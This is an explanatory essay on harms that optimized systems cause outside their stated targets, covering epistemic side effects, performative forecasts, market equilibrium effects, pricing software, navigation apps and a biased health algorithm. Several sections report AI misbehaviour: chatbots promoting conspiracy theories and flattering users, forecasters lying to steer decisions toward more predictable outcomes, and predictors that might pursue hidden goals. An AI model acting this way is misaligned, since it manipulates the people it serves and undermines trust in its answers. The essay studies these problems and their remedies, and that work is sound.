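*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) introduced the term *epistemic side effect* for an unintended change in what people or machines know or believe. The change can be a false belief, a loss of knowledge, or a true belief that does harm. In one example, Bob thinks that the mall is closed, and that it would be safe to go there if it were open. In fact it is open, and there is a pandemic. If his virtual assistant corrects only his belief about the opening hours, Bob goes to the mall and gets infected.

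Researchers tested a remedy in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal before a human comes in. The human can't see inside closed cupboards, one of which contains expired food. If the robot leaves that cupboard open, the human correctly learns that there is food inside but can't tell that it has expired, eats it and gets sick. In another scenario, the robot's shortest path knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign, and the human slips.

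The remedy is to add a term to the robot's reward that measures how well the human can expect to do afterwards, given what the human has and hasn't observed. The robot then closes the cupboard and walks around the sign. It does neither if its designers assume that the human can see everything.

The method needs a model of how the human will act on each belief, and in these experiments the researchers wrote that model by hand. The method also discourages a false belief only if the belief leaves the human worse off. A follow-up, *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), still calls avoiding such effects "an important challenge".

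### Vaccine headlines that fact-checkers didn't flag

Facebook provides large-scale evidence from early 2021, when the United States was introducing COVID-19 vaccines. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still cast doubt on the vaccines. They defined a link's impact as its persuasive effect multiplied by its exposure, which is the same kind of product as the a × b that measures an omitted variable's influence. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method:

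1. In randomized experiments, thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated.
2. Other people rated the same headlines for plausibility, political leaning and other attributes. One attribute reliably predicted a headline's effect: how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health.
3. The researchers used such ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that many people saw in the first three months of the rollout, and weighted each prediction by the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

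Flagged links lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged skeptical links did, but few people saw them. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, flagged links received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. They lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged skeptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. By these figures, removing every flagged link would have prevented about 2 percent of the combined effect.

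The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably read only the headline.

The study measured intentions to get vaccinated rather than vaccinations, and it extrapolated from 130 headlines to a hundred times as many links. Unflagged links weren't necessarily accurate. The ratio is probably more reliable than the absolute effects, because an error that inflated every headline's effect by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged.

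### Misleading people with accurate claims

A chatbot can choose its facts to suit one reader. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false.

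When the researchers let GPT-4o lie, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and its arguments against one lowered belief by 12.9 points. In the next experiment, with 818 people, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and those arguments now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Its arguments against conspiracies worked about as well as before.

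The instruction therefore removed most of the harm, partly because in 14.8 percent of the conversations the model didn't argue for the conspiracy, and people came away believing it less. When the model did argue for it, it kept 64 percent of its earlier effect. Belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could still stress suggestive facts, leave out context or place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. A verifier that checked each sentence separately would approve most of a message like that.

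The number of claims matters too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. A model told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for one told only to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the strength of this relationship was very uncertain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a truth check would remove some of this influence. But it would not stop a model from overwhelming someone with accurate claims that all favor one side.

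Some influence involves hardly any factual claims. In trust experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026), flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. A truth check would mostly miss flattery. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering.

### Effects on the shared supply of information

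People who learn something from an AI system may pass it on, so one conversation can affect what others read. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues had 1,272 people write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking with one of four newer models. The participants also rated how likely they were to share each post.

After a conversation against the theory, the share of people who would publicly post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Conversations in favor of the theory had much less effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised the share who would post in favor by 8 to 9 points, just short of statistical significance, and Gemini 3 Pro produced no significant change. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracies despite being instructed to promote them, and the share who would post in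 favor fell by 20.8 points.

The difference is surprising because Claude and Grok changed people's private beliefs by about the same amount in either direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. If false beliefs spread from person to person, this caution would lower the loop gain. But nobody published these posts, and the experiment measured intentions right after a single conversation. It can't show whether years of using chatbots make people's ideas more alike, or whether people contribute less to public websites once they can ask an AI instead.

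### Forecasts that make themselves true

People might learn to discount an AI if they could see when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate one only 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent.

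Feedback helps with physics questions because their answers don't depend on what the assistant said. But a forecast can change the outcome it describes, so the outcome may confirm a forecast that did harm. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave the name *performative prediction* to predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

Let F be a published forecast, in the form of a probability distribution over an outcome Y. Write P(Y | do(F)) for the actual distribution of Y when somebody publishes F, where "do" marks an intervention. The forecast is performative if this distribution depends on F. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast correct if

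F = P(Y | do(F)),

so that it still holds after people have reacted to it.

Suppose an AI system forecasts the chance that a town's gas stations will run dry this weekend. If it announces a chance below 50 percent, drivers buy as usual and the real chance is 10 percent. If it announces 50 percent or more, many drivers fill their tanks early and the real chance is 90 percent.

| Announced chance of a shortage | What drivers do | Real chance of a shortage |
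|---|---|---|
| 10% | Buy as usual | 10% |
| 30% | Buy as usual | 10% |
| 70% | Fill up early | 90% |
| 90% | Fill up early | 90% |

Exactly two forecasts are correct, 10 percent and 90 percent. One leads to an ordinary weekend and the other to empty pumps.

Accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. A common measure, the Brier score, penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the shortage happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a correct forecast of p, the average penalty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for both forecasts. Over many such weekends, either policy would be perfectly calibrated.

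A small change would break the tie in favor of the worse outcome. If early buying made a shortage 99 percent certain, the correct alarming forecast would have an average penalty of about 0.01, so a system that maximized accuracy would announce the shortage. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that the standard scoring rules all give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. These rules reward honesty, but when forecasts can affect events, they also reward making those events more predictable.

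Adding the missing arrow from the forecast to the drivers would make the world model correct, but wouldn't determine which forecast to publish. A verifier that checked only whether a forecast would be accurate after publication would approve both forecasts.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases is above 50 percent. Many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, so a forecast above 50 percent makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. The Texas customers who cut their power use when they expect a peak can make a peak forecast wrong in the same way.

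### Forecasting the outcome of each response

One solution is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures for several emissions scenarios. In the COVID-19 example, the forecast becomes "few cases with distancing, many without", which is correct whatever the policymakers decide.

Let A be the response. Boeken and colleagues call the target *forecast-invariant* if

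P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

meaning that once the response is known, the forecast has no further bearing on the outcome. They also give a test that uses only the causal diagram. The target is forecast-invariant in every model that fits the diagram exactly when A *d-separates* F from Y, which means that holding A fixed blocks every path between them. If A doesn't, some model with the same diagram has no correct forecast at all.

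In the gas example, the conditional forecast is "10 percent if drivers buy as usual, 90 percent if they fill up early". This can fail in two ways:

- **The forecast has another path to the outcome.** Suppose station owners also read the forecast and limit each customer to ten gallons. The forecast then affects the shortage through the owners as well as the drivers, so the response has to include both.
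- **A hidden cause affects both the response and the outcome.** Suppose a hurricane warning sends drivers to the pumps and also delays fuel trucks. If drivers rush to fill up after a reassuring forecast, there is probably a hurricane, and the trucks will be late. If they rush after an alarming forecast, they may be reacting only to the forecast. The same response therefore goes with different chances of a shortage, depending on what the forecaster announced.

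### Conditional forecasts can steer the choice

Conditioning on the response removes the forecast's effect on the outcome of each response, but the forecast can still influence which response people choose. Hudson illustrates this problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker who wants a good outcome can choose action 1, which has a 50 percent chance of producing one, or action 2, which has a 25 percent chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred.

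If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1, and the expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Suppose it instead gives action 1 only a 20 percent chance of success and reports honestly on action 2. The decision-maker now takes action 2, and the expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The forecaster gains by talking the decision-maker out of action 1, the better action, because the result of action 2 is easier to predict. The outcome will not reveal the lie, because the decision-maker never takes action 1 and the forecast for action 2 was accurate.

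Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If a forecaster steers the decision toward a more predictable action, everyone's score rises equally, so the gain cancels out. The decision-maker also judges each action by the most favorable forecast for that action.

Suppose one of two forecasters gives action 1 a 20 percent chance, the other honestly gives it 50 percent, and the decision-maker takes action 1. The dishonest forecaster's own score averages about −0.92 and the honest one's −0.69, so the dishonest forecaster loses about 0.22 by lying. If both tell the same lie, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecast about that action is honest.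 In a toy environment, training on this zero-sum score also improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that models had learned earlier.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasts about actions not taken aren't scored and can still be somewhat wrong. A decision-maker may also find it hard to ignore the less favorable forecast when two forecasters disagree. The scheme removes the reward for steering the decision, but an honest forecast still influences that decision, as the decision-maker intended.

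### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, tries to prevent a predictor from acquiring such motives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions with probabilities. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from some starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. The data distinguish facts ("the Earth orbits the Sun") from records of what people wrote ("someone wrote that the Earth is flat"), so that the predictor learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it.

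Their central requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, in which no part of the process may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have, or have had, once people use them. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out saving several versions of the predictor and keeping the one that forecast best after release, since that version may have scored well by influencing events. Later observations can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

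The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It learns to answer questions such as "how likely is a shortage if the system announces 90 percent?", treating the announcement as an intervention. A scaffold, the paper's term for ordinary, auditable code around the predictor, then decides what to release. If several forecasts would come true, the scaffold chooses by explicit criteria, which can include the predicted harm. In the gas example, it could announce 10 percent to avoid the shortage. If no forecast would come true, it can choose the one that comes closest. It can also withhold an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

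Bengio and colleagues want to prevent a predictor from developing hidden goals and pursuing them through its answers. They consider harms that need many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating a danger in ways that fit together. Their main theorem has the form

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The paper groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favored some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't supply either number. The paper argues that R is small because coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors, and that C is small because training never rewards their consequences.

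The paper assesses safety relative to the posterior rather than the real world, and treats whether the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard as a separate question. It excludes harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and deployments in which several predictors interact. It specifies what the preparation of the data must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it.

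These limits matter when the world model omits a variable. If the data contain no sign that drivers react to forecasts, an honest predictor may not predict any harm from announcing 90 percent, and the check for harm may miss it too because it relies on the same predictor. Consequence-invariant training removes an incentive to cause the shortage, but it doesn't help the predictor detect that its forecast would cause one.

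### Reporting a set of forecasts

The scaffold still has to choose when several forecasts would be self-fulfilling. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes to remove that choice because he is concerned that a capable system could use it to bring about outcomes it prefers. He doesn't want to remove the forecast's influence, since people consult a forecaster in order to act on what they learn.

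In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Announcing 10, 80 or 90 percent would each make itself true, though 80 percent is unstable. Heitzig's system reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the system announces the set C. The answer has to satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including the empty set }.

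If readers narrow the answer to any part of the set and act on that part, the resulting probability is still in the set. Every probability in the set would also result from some such reading. A smallest such set always exists. In simple cases, the system can find it by starting with f(∅), the probability if it gives no answer, and repeatedly adding the probabilities that would result if readers acted on each part of the set so far. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the set contains a single ordinary probability.

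If the town's drivers buy as usual when they hear no forecast, the smallest answer is 10 percent alone. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that includes every self-fulfilling number. That version reports both 10 and 90 percent if drivers who hear "10 or 90 percent" either buy as usual or fill up early, with the same chances of a shortage as before. People have to decide in advance which version to use, and after that the system has nothing left to choose.

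The influence remains large. In a numerical version of the startup example, the startup has a 40 percent chance of success if no answer is given. The smallest set covers roughly 10 to 26 percent, plus a few scattered points up to 40 percent, and omits the optimistic possibilities. Announcing the even-handed answer, which is the whole range from 10 to 90 percent, leads to a success rate of about 41 percent, while announcing 90 percent would have led to 90 percent.

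Heitzig presents his rule as a possible criterion for LawZero's scaffold. Other criteria let the scaffold take harm into account, so it can prefer the forecast that keeps the pumps full if it estimates harm well. Heitzig's rule ignores harm, which makes it harder to manipulate but also means it could report a set that alarms people.

Both approaches depend on knowing how people would react to answers the system never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because only the answer the system publishes can be compared with an outcome.

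## How prices and competitors respond to an optimized policy

A forecast influences people who read or hear about it, but a subsidy, tax or pricing program can also affect people who have never heard of it by changing the prices they pay. If a world model holds those prices fixed, a verifier can prove that a policy will help one group even though most of the benefit will go to another.

A market is in *equilibrium* when buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer at the current price. A *partial-equilibrium* analysis studies one part of the economy and takes prices set elsewhere as given. Partial-equilibrium studies of social programs often cover only the people in the program and take every price and wage they face as given. A *general-equilibrium* analysis lets prices and wages adjust until supply matches demand in every market. Holding prices fixed is reasonable if one family in a town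 gets help with its rent, since that won't change what apartments there cost, but helping every family might change it.

### A rent subsidy that mostly reaches landlords

Suppose an AI system proposes to pay every tenant in a town $240 a month. At a monthly rent of p dollars, 2,000 − p households want to rent an apartment, and landlords offer 800 + 0.2p apartments. Without the subsidy, supply equals demand at a rent of $1,000, with 1,000 tenants.

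If the world model holds the rent at $1,000, tenants will pay $760 after the subsidy, and 1,240 households will rent. A verifier could prove from this that no tenant will pay more than $800. But landlords offer only 1,000 apartments at that rent, so households compete for them and the rent rises until

2,000 − (p − 240) = 800 + 0.2p.

Solving for the rent gives p = $1,200. Tenants pay $960, the town gains 40 tenants instead of 240, and landlords collect $200 of every $240 subsidy. The proved limit of $800 fails because the policy raises the rent. The loop gain is negative here, so this feedback shrinks the policy's benefit but doesn't reverse it.

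How much of the subsidy tenants keep depends on how easily landlords can add apartments. If each extra dollar of rent brings s more apartments and drives away d households, tenants keep the fraction s/(s + d). In the example, s is 0.2 and d is 1, so tenants keep one sixth. If s were 5, they would keep five sixths.

A small pilot can make the policy look much better than it is. Suppose the town first pays the subsidy to a randomly chosen tenth of all households. The rent rises by only $20, so recipients pay $780 and everyone else pays $1,020. The number of tenants rises by 22 per 100 among recipients and falls by 2 per 100 among everyone else. Comparing the groups suggests a gain of 24 tenants per 100, but the full program will add only 4. The pilot is too small to raise the rent much, and the comparison counts the other group's loss of 2 as part of the benefit.

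### The Lucas critique

In this example, only the rent changes, but a policy can also change people's habits. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the statistical relationships in economic models summarize decisions people made under past policies. When a policy changes what people expect, they decide differently, and the old relationships no longer hold.

His best-known example is the Phillips curve, an apparent trade-off in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product but don't immediately know whether other prices have risen too. They produce more if they think their product has become relatively more valuable. For the whole economy, this gives

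output above trend = b × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose b is 0.5 and people have long expected 2 percent inflation. In years with 3 percent inflation, output is 0.5 percent above trend, and an economist who plots the data finds a stable trade-off. The government then raises inflation to 6 percent, expecting output to stay 2 percent above trend. Once people expect 6 percent inflation, output returns to trend.

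The slope b can change as well. It equals

b = β × τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a higher relative price, τ² is the variance of price differences between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If a new policy makes inflation more erratic, σ² rises. Sellers then attribute more of any price increase to general inflation and respond less.

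Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be for a tax credit on business equipment. Earlier researchers had implicitly assumed that companies would expect the credit to be permanent. Companies that expect it to end soon have a reason to buy equipment while it lasts. For a credit that is unavailable for five years on average and then available for one, the immediate effect on investment was about 4.5 times as large as for a credit expected to be permanent. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce this ratio somewhat.

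Economists kept adjusting their models to recent data, and Lucas agreed that the models' short-term forecasts were good and improving. But he argued that this success is no evidence that a model can compare policies nobody has tried.

Lucas proposed instead to model how behavior depends on the policy rule. He thought this could work for stable rules that people know and understand, but not for a series of unexplained decisions. How much the critique explains in practice is less certain. Keynesian economists who tested for such changes in behavior mostly looked for other causes of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

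### Tuition subsidies and help for job seekers

Research on college tuition suggests that price changes can remove nearly all of a policy's apparent effect. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated a tax-funded $500 increase in tuition subsidies in the US economy of the mid-1980s. With wages held fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3 percent. When wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46 percent, because students foresaw that more graduates would mean lower pay for graduates.

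That result comes from a model rather than an experiment, and it depends on what students expect. When the simulated students ignored future wage changes, enrollment at first rose by nearly as much as it did with fixed wages. A much larger subsidy of $5,000 also led a few people who would otherwise have gone to college to stay out, and a study that followed only the people the subsidy drew in would miss them.

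In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) measured displacement directly through a French experiment on intensive job counseling for young graduates who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. For each of 235 local labor markets, they randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers to offer counseling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), and then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer.

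In J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, job seekers offered counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than eligible job seekers in the same areas who weren't offered it. But those who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in areas without the program. The net gain of about 0.4 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In an ordinary trial, which would have compared people only within each town, the 2.5 points would have looked like a success.

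Only 35 percent of those offered counseling enrolled. The rest faced stronger competition without any help, which is one reason the average benefit of an offer was so small. In depressed areas after the 2008 recession began, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than their counterparts in areas without the program.

The evidence for displacement across all areas is weaker than it may seem from these numbers. The loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10 percent level and appeared mainly among men. Crépon and colleagues also couldn't show that displacement grew with the share of people offered counseling, perhaps because the experiment was too small. They had no data on job seekers who were ineligible for the program but may have competed for the same jobs. The advantage of those offered counseling had disappeared after a year.

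### When cash aid raises prices

Aid to poor villages allows a more direct test of price effects because a program can reach a large share of a small economy. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) studies a Mexican program that randomly assigned about 200 villages to receive boxes of food, a similar value in cash, or nothing. About 89 percent of households were eligible. Both kinds of aid let families buy more, but the boxes also added to the supply of food.

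The food boxes lowered the prices of the foods in them by 3.7 percent, and cash had no detectable effect on prices overall. However, in the less developed half of the villages, which had weaker links to outside markets and less competition among shops, cash raised food prices by an estimated 1.5 percent. In these villages, providing food instead of cash gave shoppers an additional benefit worth about 14 percent of the aid, although that estimate is uncertain and the lower prices hurt families who produced food.

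In the Philippines, cash aid may have seriously harmed children whose families didn't receive it. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the aid raised the prices of perishable foods in some markets. Stunting (being very short for one's age) rose by 11 percentage points among young children in ineligible families. The effects were larger in remote villages and where the aid was larger relative to village income, and they persisted two and a half years after the program began. A world model that covered only the recipients would omit this harm. A verifier using it could still correctly prove that every eligible family received its money and could afford more food.

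A larger program in Kenya raised prices only slightly. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in an area with 653 villages. In the peak year, the payments equaled more than 15 percent of the treated villages' economic output. Prices rose by 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent when the payments were largest.

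Eighteen months after the payments began, even households that received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they otherwise would have, mostly because local businesses paid out more in wages. Each dollar of aid increased local economic activity by about $2.50. Comparing recipients with their neighbors would therefore have understated the benefit, whereas the same kind of comparison in France overstated it.

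One likely explanation is *slack*, or unused capacity. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour, so a miller who spent most of the day waiting could grind more grain without hiring anyone. Walker, Shah and colleagues' *Slack and Economic Development* (2024) builds a model on this idea. The model reproduces much of the Kenyan evidence and predicts smaller gains in cities, where businesses have less idle capacity.

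Another explanation is openness to trade. If shops can easily bring in goods from elsewhere, local demand has little effect on prices. Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, point out that the two explanations imply different limits on expanding a program. If slack keeps prices down, prices will rise once payments to a village exceed what its idle businesses can supply. If trade keeps them down, they could rise when the program pays too many villages at once and exhausts the outside supply. Local incomes can help distinguish the two explanations, because they rise much more when idle local businesses supply the extra goods than when shops import them.

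Their model predicts flat prices and large gains in a current experiment in Malawi, where the payments exceed a year's local output in most treated villages. The experiment's final survey can test this prediction. Until then, the Kenyan result is good evidence that large payments don't always raise prices, but a modeler can't assume that prices will stay flat in a different market or at a different scale.

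### Pricing software and its competitors

Other companies can respond to a pricing algorithm much faster than villages respond to aid. German gas stations change prices several times a day and must publish them, so software can track every rival's prices. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted a pricing program from a2i Systems.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) estimates how such software affected profit margins. The researchers didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for abrupt shifts in pricing, such as more frequent changes and faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such signs appeared within four weeks. Stations that expect higher profits may be more likely to adopt, so the researchers predicted adoption from how widely each station's brand had adopted the software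 elsewhere.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, summarizes the results. Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, and by much more where stations had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none did.

Fast responses from competitors can discourage price cuts. Suppose two stations share a market of 1,000 liters an hour at a margin of 10 cents per liter, so each earns €50 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 9 cents and takes all the customers, it earns €90 an hour, but only until the other matches the cut and each earns €45.

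If the rival takes 12 hours to respond, the price cutter first gains €480, then loses it over four days at the lower margin. If software responds within six minutes, the gain is only €4 and disappears in 48 minutes. With responses that fast, neither station has much reason to cut prices, even if they never communicate. The German data fit this account. After every station in a market had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a price cut immediately but no more likely to match an increase.

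The study inferred adoption from behavior and can't show whether competing stations used the same program. But the pattern exposes a weakness in verifying such software one copy at a time. Margins rise only when both stations run the software, so a test in which only one of them adopts it would show no increase, whichever station that was.

By mid-2023, tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents to landlords, claiming that it helped landlords coordinate on higher prices. The US Justice Department sued in 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and would require any such data used to train its models to be at least a year old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

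### Navigation apps and Braess's paradox

Drivers also compete for road space. A navigation app that finds the fastest route in current traffic may give each driver good advice and still slow everyone down. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that even adding a road can have this effect.

Suppose 3,000 cars drive from a suburb to a city center every morning, and each can take one of two routes. Each route has a wide highway, which always takes 40 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes N/100 minutes if N cars use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. Drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 15 + 40 = 55 minutes.

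An app now discovers a two-minute residential street that connects the two narrow roads. In current traffic, a driver who takes it needs only 15 + 2 + 15 = 32 minutes, a saving of 23. If x drivers take the shortcut and the others still split evenly, the travel times are

32 + x/100 minutes with the shortcut, and 55 + x/200 minutes without it.

| Drivers using the shortcut | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
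|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 55 | 55 |
| 800 | 40 | 59 | 53.9 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 63 | 55 |
| 3,000 | 62 | – | 62 |

The shortcut is faster than the other routes no matter how many drivers use it, so eventually everyone takes it and every trip takes seven minutes longer than before. An app with only 800 users would shorten the average trip slightly but make the other drivers' trips longer. The results of a field test with a small group of users would look excellent.

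The table doesn't include the residents, who now have 3,000 cars a morning on their street. In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, a small town near a busy bridge to New York, closed dozens of side streets to outside drivers at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them.

### Simulated economies that respond to a policy

A planner can try to include such responses in its world model. In 2022, Stephan Zheng and colleagues published the AI Economist, a system that designs income taxes in a simulated economy. The workers in this economy gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn money. They learn how to behave through reinforcement learning, while a planner learns which tax rates to set.

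The workers keep learning as taxes change, so the planner, unlike the models Lucas criticized, doesn't rely on habits formed under an old policy. Skilled builders specialized in building, and some workers learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. Even so, the planner achieved a better trade-off between equality and productivity than a standard formula from tax theory.

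The simulation still left out most of a real economy. It had only a handful of workers, who could not move to another country, and no employers or banks. The workers cared only about money and effort, so they could not resent a tax for being unfair.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues replaced these workers with up to 100 language-model agents. Each agent had a profile based on US census statistics and decided how much to work, while another language model proposed the tax rates. Such agents can consider reasons that nobody programmed into the simulation, but good results inside the simulation can't show whether they respond to a new tax as real people would.

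### Measuring the response before a full rollout

Trials in real markets can provide that evidence. The two-step French design left some entire labor markets without a program, so it could show how people without counseling fared when others received it. A similar trial could give pricing software to every station in some towns and to none in others. It would detect a rise in margins that occurs only when every competitor adopts the software.

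Such trials are expensive, and each market counts as little more than one observation, however many people live in it. Market boundaries can also be hard to define. In Kenya, households lived within two kilometers of seven other villages on average, and much of the effect on businesses came from payments in nearby villages. Assigning whole villages would not have been enough, so Egger and colleagues also varied the share of treated villages across larger areas.

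A cheaper method combines an ordinary trial with small random price changes. Stefan Wager and Kuang Xu developed such price experiments for online marketplaces, and Evan Munro, Xu Kuang and Wager extended them to measure a policy's effects in market equilibrium. In the rent example, the town could randomly give some households a $5 rebate and charge others $5 extra. The changes average to zero, so they hardly affect the market rent, but households' responses show how demand depends on price. A similar experiment with landlords shows how supply depends on price.

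Suppose the town learns that each extra dollar of rent removes one household and adds 0.2 apartments. A pilot shows that a $240 subsidy for everyone would add 240 households at the old rent. To balance the market, the rent must then rise by

240 / (1 + 0.2) = $200,

which drives away 200 of the 240 additional households. The town can predict the true gain of 40 without paying the subsidy to everyone first.

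This is exact only if supply and demand respond to large changes at the same rate as to small ones. It also measures only responses to the prices in the experiment, so it wouldn't show that competing landlords had started to follow each other's rents. Lucas's argument also applies, because landlords who know that a $5 change will last three months have little reason to build, but they might build if they expected higher rents for 20 years. The experiment would then underestimate the long-run supply of apartments and predict too large a rent increase.

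## Deployed optimizers that met their targets while doing harm

Few organizations run a trial across whole markets before they deploy an automated system. Most choose something they can measure, such as cost or time spent, check that the system does well on it, and learn about other effects later. Pricing software, navigation apps, chatbots, and systems in health care, social media, retail and aged care have all caused harm this way.

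Nobody had formally verified any of these systems, so they can't show how often verified systems do harm, or whether writing a formal specification would have exposed the omissions sooner. But their owners usually had good evidence that the systems did what they were built to do, and proving it would not have prevented the harm.

### Accurate cost predictions that missed illness

US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a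 large academic hospital.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm would have met a specification that required similar costs at similar scores.

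However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, so an algorithm that predicted spending correctly underestimated how ill they were. This is an outside harm because sick people miss out on help even though the cost predictions are accurate.

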